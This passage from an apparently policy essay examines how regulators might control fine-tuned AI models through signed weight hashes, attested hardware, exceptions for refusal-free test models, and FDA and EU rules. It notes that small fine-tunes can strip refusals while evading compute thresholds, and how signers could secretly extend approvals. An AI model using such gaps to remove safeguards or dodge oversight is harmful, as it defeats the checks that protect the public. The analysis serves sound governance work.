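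A signer who can suspend models without the others' agreement can also threaten to do so. Expiring approvals create a similar power, since a signer can refuse to renew them. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a majority of signers, or a single signer, could extend the current rules when the signers can't agree on new ones. But a signer could then agree with all the others to withdraw a model, secretly sign an extension of the old list, and keep running the model. The proposed remedies are to require more signatures for an extension, to have machines report which version of the rules they use, and to keep each signing key in a device that numbers its signatures and won't produce two that conflict. The machines could also reject any approval that isn't in a public log.

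An international body would be most valuable where nobody trusts a government to oversee its own companies. Its inspectors could test models themselves or only check that national regulators had suitable rules. Harack and colleagues expect states under inspection to prefer the second method, which protects their secrets. But with that method, a government that wanted a model without refusals could have its own regulator certify it. Harack and colleagues take no position on whether an international body is desirable.

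### Removals with a good reason

Some testers and researchers need models without refusals, so a scheme that banned every removal of safeguards would obstruct the research it relies on. To find out whether a model knows how to make a weapon, a tester needs a version that will answer, because a refusal doesn't reveal what the model knows. Researchers who build detectors for bad fine-tunes need examples to test them on, and several of the studies behind this procedure created dozens.

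The approver could instead sign an exception with conditions attached:

Sign(Hash(weights), permitted machines, purpose, expiry date).

The attested server software would then load the file only on those machines and only until that date. For a model without refusals, the permitted machines could be a few isolated servers with no public users. Hardware can enforce the list of machines and the date, but it can't check whether a request serves the stated purpose, so the approver should also limit who can use the model and require a record of that use.

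Without further rules, "safety testing" could become the standard excuse for removing safeguards, and a government could grant itself a permanent exception for military or intelligence work. The scheme could require more signatures for an exception than for an ordinary fine-tune, and publish the number of exceptions even if the details stay secret. It could also rule out exceptions for any machine that serves the public.

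Operators and users also need protection from the signers. Aarne and Petrie suggest that some approved work, such as running a model confirmed to be safe, could stay permitted forever. A government then couldn't shut the model down for political reasons. But if someone found a backdoor a year later, the signers couldn't withdraw their approval. A compromise would be to guarantee each approval for a fixed period and allow earlier suspension only if someone demonstrates a fault.

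### What existing law does about modified products

Medical regulators already deal with software that changes after approval. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets the manufacturer of an AI-based medical device submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. Under guidance that the FDA finalised in December 2024, the plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will make and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. For software that looks for tumours in scans, a plan might allow retraining on images from new scanners, as long as accuracy stays above an agreed level.

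This approach would suit the customer-support company that retrains every month. Its plan could allow up to 50,000 new conversations, specify an approved training program, set a maximum step size, and require each new model to pass a refusal test. The approver would study the plan once, and attested hardware could then test each new model and sign the hashes of those that passed. Specialists could spend their time on models outside the plan.

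The FDA's version wouldn't reliably expose a small fine-tune that removes safeguards. The manufacturer tests whether the changed product meets criteria agreed in advance, and if the plan doesn't include a refusal test, that testing would miss the removal. Even with such a test, the FDA relies on the manufacturer's honesty and records, and doesn't require proof of which weights the machines in use have loaded.

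The European Commission uses a much cruder measure, the computing power that a modification takes. Under its July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's general-purpose AI model becomes a provider under the EU's AI Act, with legal duties of its own, if, as a rule of thumb, the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the limit is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models that the law classes as posing systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ for others.

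Meta trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 15 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning all the weights takes roughly as much computing power per token as the original training, so another company would have to fine-tune the model on about 5 trillion tokens to reach the limit. If the 30,000 customer-support conversations average 1,000 tokens each, they contain 30 million tokens, about 1/170,000 of that amount. Ten harmful examples can weaken this model's refusals, and training on them would also fall far below the limit.

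A model's original developer could still break European law by removing safeguards. Under the guidelines, the developer remains the provider when it fine-tunes its own model, and must keep assessing and reducing systemic risk if the model poses it. But a regulator cannot use the computing limit to detect a removal, whoever carries it out, because almost no fine-tune reaches that limit. Every fine-tune changes the hash, so a new hash is the better trigger for a check, as long as the check is an automatic refusal test that costs a few dollars.
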